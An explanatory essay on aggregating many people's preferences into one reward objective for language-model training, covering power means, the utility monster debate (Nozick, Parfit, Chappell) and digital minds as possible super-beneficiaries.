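# Utility monsters and high-intensity stakeholders when many people's rewards are averaged

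## Combining many people's rewards into one objective

Companies train one language model for many people, who want different things from it. Training needs a single objective, a number to maximize, so someone has to decide how to combine those people's wishes into that number. Economists and moral philosophers have worked on the same problem for whole societies for much longer. They represent a person's well-being as a number called utility. Machine-learning researchers use the term reward for a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. A stakeholder is any person or group whose reward enters the combined objective. The obvious way to combine rewards is to average them, and there are many kinds of average. Some give great influence to people with very strong preferences, while others give it to people who are very hard to please.

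### How one model comes to serve people who disagree

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score. Further training pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The result is a policy, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt.

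The reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. This is harmless if the annotators share a view and merely make mistakes, because fitting the model averages the mistakes out. But if they really disagree, as Halpern and colleagues point out, fitting one score already aggregates their preferences, and it resolves the disagreement by a rule that no one has written down.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the information lost when everyone's comparisons are pooled. Half the population gives three possible answers rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, each answer beats each of the others exactly half the time. A reward model trained only on the pooled comparisons has no basis for ranking the middle answer first and may, by chance, favor one of the others,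 which gives half the people a reward of 0. If the developers keep the two groups apart and learn a reward for each, they can see that the middle answer gives both groups 1/2. Whether it ranks first still depends on how they combine the two groups' rewards. The average is 1/2 for all three answers, while the product and the minimum are both highest for the middle one.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a working system of this kind. Small groups of UK-based participants wrote short opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model drafted 16 consensus statements, a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, and a formula combined the predictions into one score per draft. The group then rated the highest-scoring draft.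 The formula came from the family of averages that most of this literature uses.

### The power mean

For n stakeholders with positive rewards u_1, ..., u_n, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ u_i^p)^(1/p).

To compute it, raise every reward to the power p, take the plain average of the results, and undo the power with the matching root. For three people with rewards of 2, 4 and 9, the exponent makes this difference:

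| Exponent p | Usual names | Value for (2, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | minimum; egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare | 2 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 3.48 |
| 0 | geometric mean; Nash welfare | 4.16 |
| 1 | plain average; utilitarian welfare | 5 |
| 2 | quadratic mean | 5.80 |
| → ∞ | maximum | 9 |

Three of these rows are limits. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but for p close to 0, u^p is close to 1 + p·ln u, so the formula approaches the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average of the rewards' logarithms. At large negative p, the smallest reward dominates the sum. For example, with p = −10, the term for the person at 2 is 1,024 times the term for the person at 4, and the mean is 2.23, close to the smallest reward. At large positive p, the largest reward dominates instead. The maximin rule chooses the option whose smallest reward is highest, and an objective with p close to 1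 is called near-utilitarian.

The power mean rises with its exponent p whenever the rewards differ, a standard result that Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) restate in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. But a decision depends on how the options rank at a given p. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The plain average is 2 for both. The geometric mean is 2 for the first and 1.73 for the second, so p = 0 favors the first. When p is above 1, the mean favors unequal outcomes instead, which is why Kim and colleagues, like most writers on fairness, stop at p = 1.

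How much the exponent matters in practice varies. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can lead to a dramatically different policy, but Bakker and colleagues tried several exponents on their consensus statements and found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement. This is probably partly because a model had written every draft to appeal to the whole group. Few drafts delighted one person and appalled another, so there was little for different exponents to rank differently.

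Because a policy can produce different outcomes on different occasions, we also need to decide whether to take expectations before or after combining people's rewards. Suppose a policy gives two people 1 and 9 half the time, and 9 and 1 the other half. Each person's expected reward is 5, so the geometric mean of their expectations is 5. The geometric mean of each outcome is 3, so taking the expectation afterward gives 3. Kim and colleagues consider both orders and suggest taking expectations first when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate, and scoring each outcome separately when a single run matters. The two orders always give the same result at p = 1.

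### What the numbers must mean

This arithmetic makes sense only if one person's 4 is comparable to another person's 4. The standard theory of utility derives a person's numbers from their choices among gambles, which doesn't make them comparable between people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that the theory fixes the numbers only up to a change of unit and an added constant. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten, or adding ten to each, gives numbers that describe the same choices. Comparing people therefore requires a further assumption, and different exponents require different ones.

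This example has two people, Ana and Ben, and two options. Option X gives Ana a reward of 1 and Ben a reward of 9. Option Y gives Ana 3 and Ben 4. The table shows which option wins under each rule, first with these numbers and then after various changes of scale.

| Change | X (Ana, Ben) | Y (Ana, Ben) | Maximin | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 9 | 3, 4 | Y | Y | X |
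| Add 10 for both | 11, 19 | 13, 14 | Y | X | X |
| Add 10 for Ana only | 11, 9 | 13, 4 | X | X | X |
| Multiply Ana's by 10 | 10, 9 | 30, 4 | X | Y | Y |
| Multiply both by 10 | 10, 90 | 30, 40 | Y | Y | X |

Adding a constant to Ana's rewards alone doesn't change whether X or Y has the higher plain average, because it raises both averages equally. But the plain average needs comparable units, and multiplying Ana's rewards by ten changes the winner. Maximin needs comparable levels because it depends on which of the two people is worse off, and any change to Ana's numbers alone can alter that. Applying the same order-preserving change to both people's numbers doesn't affect maximin's choice, even if the change stretches the scale unevenly. The geometric mean's ranking doesn't depend on units. Zhong and colleagues recall that it is the only member of the family with this property, and that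 the plain average is the only one whose ranking doesn't depend on where each person's zero lies.

In the second row, adding 10 to everyone's reward changes the geometric mean's choice from Y to X, even though the addition doesn't obviously favor anyone. Adding any amount above 1 has the same effect, and adding exactly 1 produces a tie. The same can happen with any finite exponent except 1, so these exponents require rewards with a meaningful zero. All of them except 0, the geometric mean, also require everyone's rewards to be in a common unit.

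*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers. Suppose that levels and differences of well-being are comparable between people but there is no natural zero. Suppose also that the rule treats people alike, counts a gain to anyone as an improvement, ignores people whom the choice does not affect, and does not systematically favor inequality. With three or more people, only two kinds of rule meet these conditions. One ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities whenever the sums differ. The other is leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. Using a compromise exponent such as p = 0 or p = −1 therefore requires first defining what a reward of zero is.

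*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that only the difference between two rewards matters in a reward model that learns from human comparisons. Annotators therefore don't have to give consistent absolute ratings, but the zero point is arbitrary, so designers have to choose one. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward, large enough to keep them all positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different best policy.

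Requiring positive rewards avoids practical problems. A negative number may not have a real root, and a product can rank a worse outcome higher, since rewards of −2 and −3 multiply to 6 while rewards of 1 and 2 multiply to only 2. Zeros also cause problems. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with a welfare of 0 makes both the product and the minimum 0, whatever everyone else has. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this family of objectives to decide whose preferences should get scarce human labels, and it avoids zeros by adding 0.5 to utilities that lie between 0 and 1.

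But for any fixed exponent, a larger constant brings the result closer to the plain average, because the differences between people become smaller relative to the shifted rewards. For example, the rewards 2, 4 and 9 have a geometric mean of 4.16 and a plain average of 5. Adding 100 to each reward, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 100 again gives 4.96. A designer who sets p = 0 and adds a large constant for safety therefore has a near-utilitarian objective.

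One fix is to measure each person's gain over their fallback, the outcome they would have without an agreement, and choose the outcome that maximizes the product of these gains. This is John Nash's bargaining solution. Changing the units or zero point of a person's reward scale doesn't affect the result, as long as the reward for their fallback is converted to the new scale too. However, someone has to choose the fallbacks.

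### The same letter for different exponents

Several of the works above use a different letter for the same family or reverse its scale, so comparing results across papers requires checking each paper's notation first.

| Work | Symbol | Plain average at | Geometric mean at | Minimum at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Zhong and colleagues | α | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Ding and colleagues | ρ | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
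| Bakker and colleagues | α | 0 | 1 | ∞ |

Bakker and colleagues use α to measure aversion to inequality and set the exponent to 1 − α. Ding and colleagues leave off the outer root and add up u^ρ/ρ, or log u when ρ = 0. This ranks the options in the same order.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also write α, but their formula belongs to another family:

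(1/α) log((1/n) Σ exp(α·r_i)).

Here α = 0 stands for the plain average, by definition and as the limit. Minus infinity gives the minimum and plus infinity the maximum. For the rewards 2, 4 and 9, setting α = 1 gives 7.91, far toward the best-off person, and α = −1 gives 2.97. The two families are close relatives, since this formula is the logarithm of the power mean of exp(r_i). (To add to the confusion, the same paper uses α once more in a formula for pooling probabilities, and there 0 does mean the geometric mean.)

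The exponential family, which economists call the Kolm–Pollak family, has an advantage for learned rewards because adding a constant to everyone's reward raises the result by that constant and changes no decision. It also works with negative rewards. However, its rankings depend on the unit of reward. With α = −1, option Y beats option X in the example of Ana and Ben, but X beats Y if all four rewards are divided by ten. The formula contains only the product of α and the reward, so α determines how much the worst-off count only when the unit is stated. Rankings by power means don't change when everyone's unit changes by the same factor, so the choice between the families depends on whether the unit or the zero is easier to defend.

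### Three things that "intensity" can mean

People who worry about very intense preferences in an average may have any of three traits in mind, and a stakeholder can have one without the others. Shulman and Bostrom discuss all three in connection with possible conscious machines.

A stakeholder's conversion rate is how much reward they gain from one unit of a shared resource. A digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, so it would gain far more subjective time than a human from the same extension of life. The rate alone does not determine where the gains stop. Someone's reward may rise from 50 to 55 with the first unit and not rise at all with the next hundred.

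A stakeholder's range is the distance between their best and worst outcomes. Shulman and Bostrom speculate about minds capable of more bliss than any human brain can produce. A stakeholder can have a wide range but a poor conversion rate, like a person who could rise from 0 to 100 but only with an enormous amount of help. For the purpose of choosing a policy, a high-intensity stakeholder is one whose reward changes much more than other people's between the outcomes actually available.

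Level is how high the reward is to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. If that is all it wants, it is fully satisfied under every policy. With any finite exponent, it adds the same term to every option's sum, so it has no effect on which option wins. Level matters only when the reward can also change, and then it matters a great deal for every exponent except 1.

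When p is near 1, stakeholders with high conversion rates or wide ranges can decide the outcome for everyone. They resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. As p falls, the advantage shifts to stakeholders whose reward stays low or rises slowly whatever anyone does for them. Philosophers discuss this problem as "expensive tastes".

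## Nozick's utility monster and the replies to it

Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in two sentences while discussing how people may treat animals. The discussion appears in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He examines "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", his name for the view that we should maximize the total happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Nozick doubts that utilitarianism is adequate even for animals. To show why, he imagines beings that get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Utilitarianism seems to require feeding everyone to such a monster, which he finds unacceptable.

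### The argument step by step

1. Utilitarianism requires whatever produces the greatest total utility.
2. There could be a being that gains more utility from every sacrifice other people make than those people lose.
3. If such a being existed, sacrificing everyone to it would produce the greatest total utility, so utilitarianism would require the sacrifice.
4. Sacrificing everyone to it would be wrong.
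5. Therefore utilitarianism is false.

The argument works just as well against the plain average, because dividing the total by the number of people in a fixed group never changes which option scores highest.

Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, and Shulman and Bostrom quote Nozick's sentence with "sums" where the excerpt has "gains". "Gains" suits the argument better, because only changes in utility affect which option ranks highest.

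The word "any" is important too. Suppose an ordinary person gains 10 from a first unit of food, 5 from a second and 3.3 from a third. A being that gains 12 from every unit gets all the food. A being that gains 4 from every unit gets what remains after everyone else has had two units. Barta calls the first a universal monster and the second a partial one. Nozick's conclusion that everyone must be sacrificed requires a universal monster. Barta argues that unequal treatment alone is unobjectionable. For example, a taller person may need more food, and a dying patient needs a doctor sooner than someone with a minor injury. Barta also objects that a being whose utility never stops rising would require infinite resources, which nobody can supply, but concedes that a monster could take everything there is.

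Nozick then applies the idea to people, who would be "utility devourers" of animals if they always gained far more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost. In that case, the mixed position would allow them to sacrifice animals almost every time, which he thinks ranks animals too low.

### One being against everyone else

Sacrificing all of humanity to a utility monster conflicts with several moral convictions, most of which aren't specific to utility monsters. *Negative Utility Monsters* (Chappell, 2021) sets aside two of them. Some people object to any morality that demands great sacrifices for others, however deserving those others are, and some object to violating one person's rights to benefit another.

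The objection about rights is Nozick's own main argument against utilitarianism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he accepts that a person may reasonably undergo some pain now for a greater benefit later. But he argues that when one person suffers for another, no larger social being enjoys the benefit, because there are only separate people with separate lives. The argument doesn't depend on a utility monster, since it also forbids killing one person to save five ordinary people. The encyclopedia entry adds that Nozick makes his task too easy, since utilitarians don't have to believe in a social being. They can take as a starting premise that it is rational to keep net harm low, whoever suffers it.

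According to Chappell, the monster adds the apparent absurdity of letting a single individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined. To isolate this, he considers a pile of resources that nobody owns yet. Giving all of it to the monster violates no property rights, so if it still seems wrong, the reason must be that one being's interests have outweighed everyone else's.

Choosing a policy for a language model is usually more like this case than like a sacrifice. Nobody owns the model's answers in advance, so people whose preferences lose out can rarely complain that something was taken from them. They can still complain that one person's rewards counted for more than everybody else's.

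### Parfit: a life too good to imagine

The philosopher Derek Parfit (2004) replies in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. For one being to produce the greatest total by taking all of mankind's resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as other people's, and Parfit argues that we can't imagine such a life even dimly. In an earlier version, which Barta quotes, he compares the gap between the monster's life and the best human life to the gap between that human life and the life of a barely conscious creature, such as an oyster.

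Barta answers that a monster counts against the theory as long as it is possible, even if none exists. But this misses Parfit's point, which is about what we can imagine. Parfit accepts technically impossible cases as tests and offers one himself, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". If a very good life counts for 100 and one of these lives for 1, then more than a trillion of them have a greater total than ten billion very good lives. Parfit calls this population another utility monster, one that we can imagine. Maximizing totals implies that the vast population is better, which Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion and most people find hard to accept. His reply is a poor defense of maximizing totals because it replaces one troublesome example with a clearer one.

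The reply also challenges only the fourth premise of Nozick's argument. It gives us a reason to distrust our reaction to the monster, but the first three premises can still be true. The largest gains count most in a sum, whether or not anyone can imagine gains that large. The numbers in a dataset may have no upper limit, even if there is a limit to how well a life can go.

In a small group, a person can outweigh everyone else without being extraordinary either. If nine people would each lose 1 unit, someone who gains 10 outweighs them all, and a difference of that size is easy to imagine. Parfit arrives at "millions" because he sets one being against all of humanity.

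### Chappell: a monster in agony

Chappell shares Parfit's difficulty and tries to repair the example by supposing that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of excellent life, so that no moment has to be unimaginably good. He doubts that this is enough, because a hundred more good years seem to be worth less than twice as much as fifty. It would seem foolish, for example, to give up a guaranteed fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or immediate death. One possible reason is that people can complete their main life projects within a normal lifespan, and further time is a minor bonus.

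So Chappell instead imagines a "Negative Utility Monster" that can't die and suffers immensely at every moment of an arbitrarily long life. Following Parfit, he holds that there is no plausible limit on how bad accumulated suffering can be. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of agony. If nobody owns the resources yet, Chappell finds it very plausible that the monster should get them all. If he is right, letting one individual outweigh everyone else, which seemed distinctive of Nozick's objection, isn't a fault in itself.

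He then considers taking resources that people already have, even if they die as a result. To leave out the interests of later generations, he supposes that humanity is about to end anyway. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here but still thinks it defensible. People who reject it may be favoring themselves merely because they happened to have the resources already.

Chappell gives two explanations for why Nozick's original case looks so damning. The first is that readers fail to imagine the monster. They picture an already happy creature becoming slightly happier, judge correctly that this isn't worth everyone's lives, and mistake that judgment for an objection to maximizing utility. The second is that readers who insist they can imagine the monster may hold the common view, called prioritarianism, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this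 view, the gains of Nozick's monster have low priority because it starts from a neutral or good life, while the suffering monster's relief has the highest priority.

An anonymous referee gave Chappell a case that neither explanation covers. The suffering monster's welfare is −220, and nine other individuals are at −200. Each of ten units of a resource would raise the monster's welfare by 2 points or anyone else's by 1.

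| Allocation | Monster | Each of the other nine | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −220 | −200 | −2,020 | −220 |
| All ten units to the monster | −200 | −200 | −2,000 | −200 |
| One unit to each individual | −218 | −199 | −2,009 | −218 |

Giving the monster everything produces the higher total, helps the worst-off individual most and leaves everyone equal. Yet some people prefer to give one unit to each. Chappell objects that identical treatment is fair when people's interests are identical, but here one individual has a greater need and benefits more from each unit. He suspects the opposing intuition is tentative at best, though he allows he may be wrong.

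People who do prefer the equal split can't get it by lowering the exponent of a power mean. After adding 300 to every number to make them all positive, giving the monster everything leaves all ten people at 100. The equal split leaves one at 82 and nine at 101, for a plain average of 99.1. Lowering the exponent p reduces the mean of unequal rewards but keeps the mean of equal rewards at 100, so the equal split scores lower at every p up to 1. This holds for any constant that makes all the numbers positive. The power mean can't capture this intuition because it depends only on people's final rewards, and the intuition is about how much help each person receives.

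If Chappell's first explanation is right, Nozick's case gives designers of a combined objective no reason to reject the plain average. But that explanation assumes that wellbeing has a limit, and learned rewards may not be limited in the same way. If the second explanation is right, the case is a reason to give the worse-off more weight than the plain average does. Chappell notes that utilitarians can treat priority for the worse-off as a useful rule of thumb, because resources usually do more good for people who have little. A designer who instead accepts it as a basic principle will choose a lower exponent, and may then face what Theron Pummer calls the "priority monster", someone so badly off that their slightest relief justifies great harm to everyone else.

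### Monsters that depend on the rule of comparison

Parfit and Chappell both assume that one being's gains can be compared with another's losses. Someone who thinks that utility only represents preferences can reply that Nozick has not described a monster. Choices alone don't show how one person's utility compares with another's, so the second premise has no meaning without a rule for comparing them. This reply doesn't work against people who identify utility with happiness. For them, a monster is a being that feels far greater joy or far deeper misery than others do, and its feelings don't depend on anyone's choice of scale.

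If utility only represents preferences, a monster is someone whom the chosen rule gives a very large influence over the collective decision. Sometimes there is a good reason for that influence, and the rule's defenders should accept the result. But a bad rule can give the same influence to ordinary people.

Suppose a rule assigns everyone a utility of 0 for getting nothing and 1 for a cup of coffee. In a group of 100, 99 people would trade a certain cup of coffee for a chance of a day off if the chance is at least one in five, so a day off has a utility of 5 for each of them. Dana, the remaining member, barely cares for coffee and would accept a chance as low as one in 500, so a day off has a utility of 500 for her. If the group must choose between a day off for Dana and a day off for the other 99, the totals are 500 for Dana and 495 for the others. Dana's total is higher because she is nearly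 indifferent to coffee, which sets the unit, and it isn't evidence that she enjoys days off more than anyone else does. If the rule instead assigns everyone a utility of 1 for a day off, the totals are 99 for the others and 1 for Dana.

Adding people's utilities can also favor selfish people. If Ana cares only about her own welfare, while Ben cares about Ana's as much as his own, the sum counts Ana's welfare twice and Ben's once. Ben then gets a resource only if he would gain more than twice as much from it as she would. A rule that counted only what people want for themselves would remove this advantage but ignore part of what Ben wants.

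Choosing the plain average doesn't settle how to compare people. Shulman and Bostrom note that the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, the best collective objective is a weighted sum of utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Anyone who trains a model on combined rewards has already chosen weights, deliberately or not, so the utility monster can't be dismissed as undefined. A person's numbers may be large only because of the scale, and rescaling everyone's numbers to a common spread is one way to set the weights.

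### Digital minds as "super-beneficiaries"

Shulman and Bostrom argue that future technology could make Nozick's monster real. Because they think "monster" might be offensive when applied to a being with great needs or an extraordinarily good life, they use two other terms. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more even if they are no stronger than a human's. In a combined objective, a super-beneficiary would have larger changes in reward, while a super-patient's reward would be given more weight.

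Their argument doesn't depend on any single theory of wellbeing. They describe nine ways digital minds might surpass humans, and which ones are relevant depends on the theory. If wellbeing is pleasure, engineers might design minds that never tire of it. If wellbeing consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and moral virtue, digital minds might have more of these than any human. Needing fewer resources to live would matter on almost any theory. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

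They also give a reason to doubt that human pleasure marks a natural limit. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating offers a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made pain more intense, second for second, than pleasure, and engineers wouldn't have to copy the imbalance. The limit on good lives that, in Chappell's first explanation, makes Nozick's monster seem incoherent could then be a fact about evolved brains rather than about wellbeing.

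Critics have attacked several of these routes, including the extra subjective time that a digital mind might gain from fast hardware. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen examines accounts of what subjective duration could be and finds none on which it plausibly changes how much an experience contributes to someone's welfare. A commenter on the paper responds by imagining two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed. If both have equally good experiences, the faster brain can fit twice as many into a year. Even if Mogensen is right, the other routes remain open.

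A researcher for Arb Research, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, doubts that the most intense possible pleasure can differ between minds. The researcher argues that, on one of the best available accounts of how to compare minds, every conscious mind's greatest pleasure is equally intense. A commenter suggests getting around this by digitally copying a human brain and altering it in steps, each of which clearly strengthens its experiences. The researcher also finds little support for the idea of superhumanly strong preferences. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this problem, since methods that give every agent an equal say mostly rule out such preferences.

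The same researcher points out that Shulman and Bostrom list rapid copying as a route to super-beneficiaries, although a large population may contain no individual who is unusually efficient. This is a fair correction to the definition, but it doesn't affect a sum of rewards, because a thousand identical minds change the total as much as one mind whose rewards change a thousand times as much. The distinction matters when designers limit each individual's influence, because copies can get around such a limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of the same problem in politics, where "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

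Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. They asked what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind is created. Respondents were to assume that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%. Skeptics saw technical barriers and little commercial reason to build such minds, and some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others thought the share would be either negligible or dominant. If one digital mind in a thousand had 1,000 times the capacity of the others, it would account for about half the total. Because the question covers only ten years, the low median is weak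 evidence about whether super-beneficiaries are possible in the long run.

Researchers also disagree about which systems could have welfare at all. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. According to this work, current AI systems have morally important interests only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet their requirements in some non-obvious way. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, discusses a 2025 paper in which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language models can have wellbeing without consciousness if wellbeing consists in satisfied desires or objective goods. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median probability of only 10% that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. Dorsch and colleagues (2025), whose proposal the guide *Digital Minds* summarizes,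 would instead base a claim to care on an entity's dependence on constant exchange with its environment to rebuild its unstable parts. Ordinary software would presumably fail that test, however intense its preferences appeared to be.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that super-beneficiaries, if they existed, would also create difficulties for people who reject utilitarianism. If a government paid every person and every digital mind the same basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive as the digital population grew. Dividing the money according to benefit would be worse for humans, since the same sum might buy a digital mind a year of life and a human a day. The Arb Research critic replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments, because many countries give disabled people extra support without discriminating against anyone else. This reply addresses the problem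 with equal payments, since humans could be paid more because their needs cost more, but it doesn't address a rule that money should go wherever it does the most good.

Shulman and Bostrom themselves propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. They estimate that this would achieve about 99.99% of the best possible total and give humans at least 90% of what they could get from having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. The critic notes that they don't explain the 90% figure, which presumably relies on extra wealth mattering less to people the richer they are. The reasons for the compromise are moral uncertainty and avoiding conflict. Someone who cared only about the total would still give the last 0.01% to the super-beneficiaries.

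## How a rising exponent favors high-intensity stakeholders

Maximizing total reward would mean giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, because only the reward produced by each unit of resources matters. With a lower exponent, how much reward each person already has matters too.

### Weight and pull

A change in policy usually raises some people's rewards and lowers others'. To find its effect on the objective, write the definition of the power mean as M_p^p = (1/n) Σ u_i^p and differentiate both sides with respect to one person's reward, u_i. The result is p·M_p^(p−1)·(∂M_p/∂u_i) = (1/n)·p·u_i^(p−1). Dividing by p·M_p^(p−1) leaves

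∂M_p/∂u_i = (1/n)(u_i/M_p)^(p−1).

This is stakeholder i's weight, the amount the objective rises per unit of extra reward for that person. The formula also holds at p = 0, with the geometric mean as M_p. A person's pull is their weight times the change in their reward. When the policy changes slightly, the change in the objective is the sum of everyone's pulls. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) prove a version in which some groups can count for more than others in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*. They study how to choose what to measure when several populations must share one set of measurements, such as the questions on a health questionnaire.

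The table gives the weights of three people with rewards of 2, 4 and 9. The last column shows the effect of adding 0.03 to the best-off person's reward and taking 0.01 from each of the others.

| Exponent p | Weight at 2 | Weight at 4 | Weight at 9 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.011 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.006 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.003 |
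| 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.52 | +0.012 |

At p = 1 everyone's weight is 1/n, but a person's pull also depends on how much their reward changes. Someone who gains 10 can therefore outweigh nine people who each lose 1, which couldn't happen under "one person, one vote".

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes this geometrically, representing each answer by a list of numerical features and each person's preferences by a vector that turns those features into a reward. The vector's direction represents what the person wants, and its length represents how strongly they want it. The model that maximizes the sum of rewards follows the average of these vectors, so a vector ten times as long shifts the average ten times as far. Suppose nine people want shorter answers with strength 1 and one person wants longer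 answers with strength 10. The average points toward longer answers, and the best model under this objective gives the longer answer every time. The nine can still get their way on questions where the tenth person has little at stake.

With other exponents, a person's weight also depends on their level of reward. The ratio of two people's weights is the ratio of their rewards, raised to the power p − 1. The person with less reward has more weight when p is below 1, but when p is above 1, the person with more reward does, even if both have the same amount at stake. At p = 2, someone with a reward of 9 has 4.5 times the weight of someone with a reward of 2.

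Lowering the exponent reduces a high-intensity stakeholder's influence only once their reward is higher than other people's, because the weights depend on reward levels. Two people whose rewards are both 5 have equal weights at every p. If a small change would raise one person's reward by 1 and lower the other's by 0.1, the gain counts ten times as much as the loss, whatever the exponent.

Multiplying all of a person's rewards by c, however, multiplies that person's term in the sum by c^p, which has the same effect on the ranking of options as counting the person c^p times. Someone whose rewards are ten times as large therefore counts as ten people at p = 1, about three at p = 0.5 and a hundred at p = 2. At p = 0 the person counts once, so the units of their rewards don't affect how the geometric mean ranks options. Moulin notes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that people can gain by exaggerating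 the scale of their utility when the rule is the plain sum and by understating it when the rule is maximin, but that neither distortion affects the ranking under the geometric mean.

### Dividing a budget

The effect is easiest to see with a resource that people can divide in any proportion. Let x_i be stakeholder i's share, and suppose that the reward is u_i = a_i·x_i, where a_i is the conversion rate. For p between 0 and 1, maximizing the power mean is the same as maximizing Σ (a_i·x_i)^p. At the best division, moving a sliver from one person to another makes no difference, so p·a_i^p·x_i^(p−1) must be the same for everyone. Solving for x_i gives

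x_i proportional to a_i^(p/(1−p)).

The formula also holds at p = 0 and for negative p. When p is negative, the power is negative, so people with high conversion rates get less. In the next table, one person has a conversion rate of 10, nine people have a rate of 1, and there are 100 units to divide.

| Exponent p | Power p/(1−p) | Share of the person with a = 10 | That person's reward | Reward of each other person |
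|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 3.4% | 34 | 10.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53% | 526 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 99.1% | 991 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.99999% | 1,000 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | no limit | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

At p = 0, everyone gets an equal share of the resource, although the person with the high rate gets ten times as much reward from it. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, that person's share grows from about half of the resource to nearly all of it. This part of the table fits well with Kim and colleagues' warning that a small change in p can produce a dramatically different policy.

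The formula also shows where one person's share passes one half. If that person's conversion rate is r times everyone else's, it happens at

p = ln(n−1) / (ln(n−1) + ln r).

With nine other people, the crossing point is 0.49 for r = 10 and 0.76 for r = 2. It moves closer to 1 as the number of other people grows, but slowly, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. Against a million others, someone with ten times their rate gets half the budget at p = 0.86, and someone with a thousand times their rate does so at p = 0.67.

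At p = 1, the plain average gives the whole budget to the person with the highest rate, however small their advantage. If one person has a rate of 1.01 and nine have a rate of 1, the first person gets everything. That person's share is only 10.8% at p = 0.9 and 23% at p = 0.99, but it reaches 99.96% at p = 0.999. So a near-utilitarian objective can treat people with nearly identical rates almost equally and still give nearly all of the budget to someone with a much higher rate.

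Weighting people differently doesn't prevent this outcome at p = 1. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a logistics company that trains an agent to maximize completed deliveries. When service to some locations gets worse, the engineers increase the reward for deliveries there, and the agent starts to neglect other locations instead. This is what should happen in the linear model, because reweighting only changes who has the highest weighted conversion rate, and that person gets the whole budget.

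Moulin gives the example of people who work in one room, all hear the same radio, and have to divide its time between stations. Each person likes one station and gets nothing from the others. Suppose station X has eight fans, who each get a utility of 1 when it is on all the time, and station Y has two fans, who each get 5. Maximizing the plain sum means playing only Y, since 10 is more than 8. Moulin writes that this approach can end up serving "a handful of very vocal supporters". Maximizing the geometric mean gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, so X gets 80% and Y gets 20%, however strongly anyone feels.

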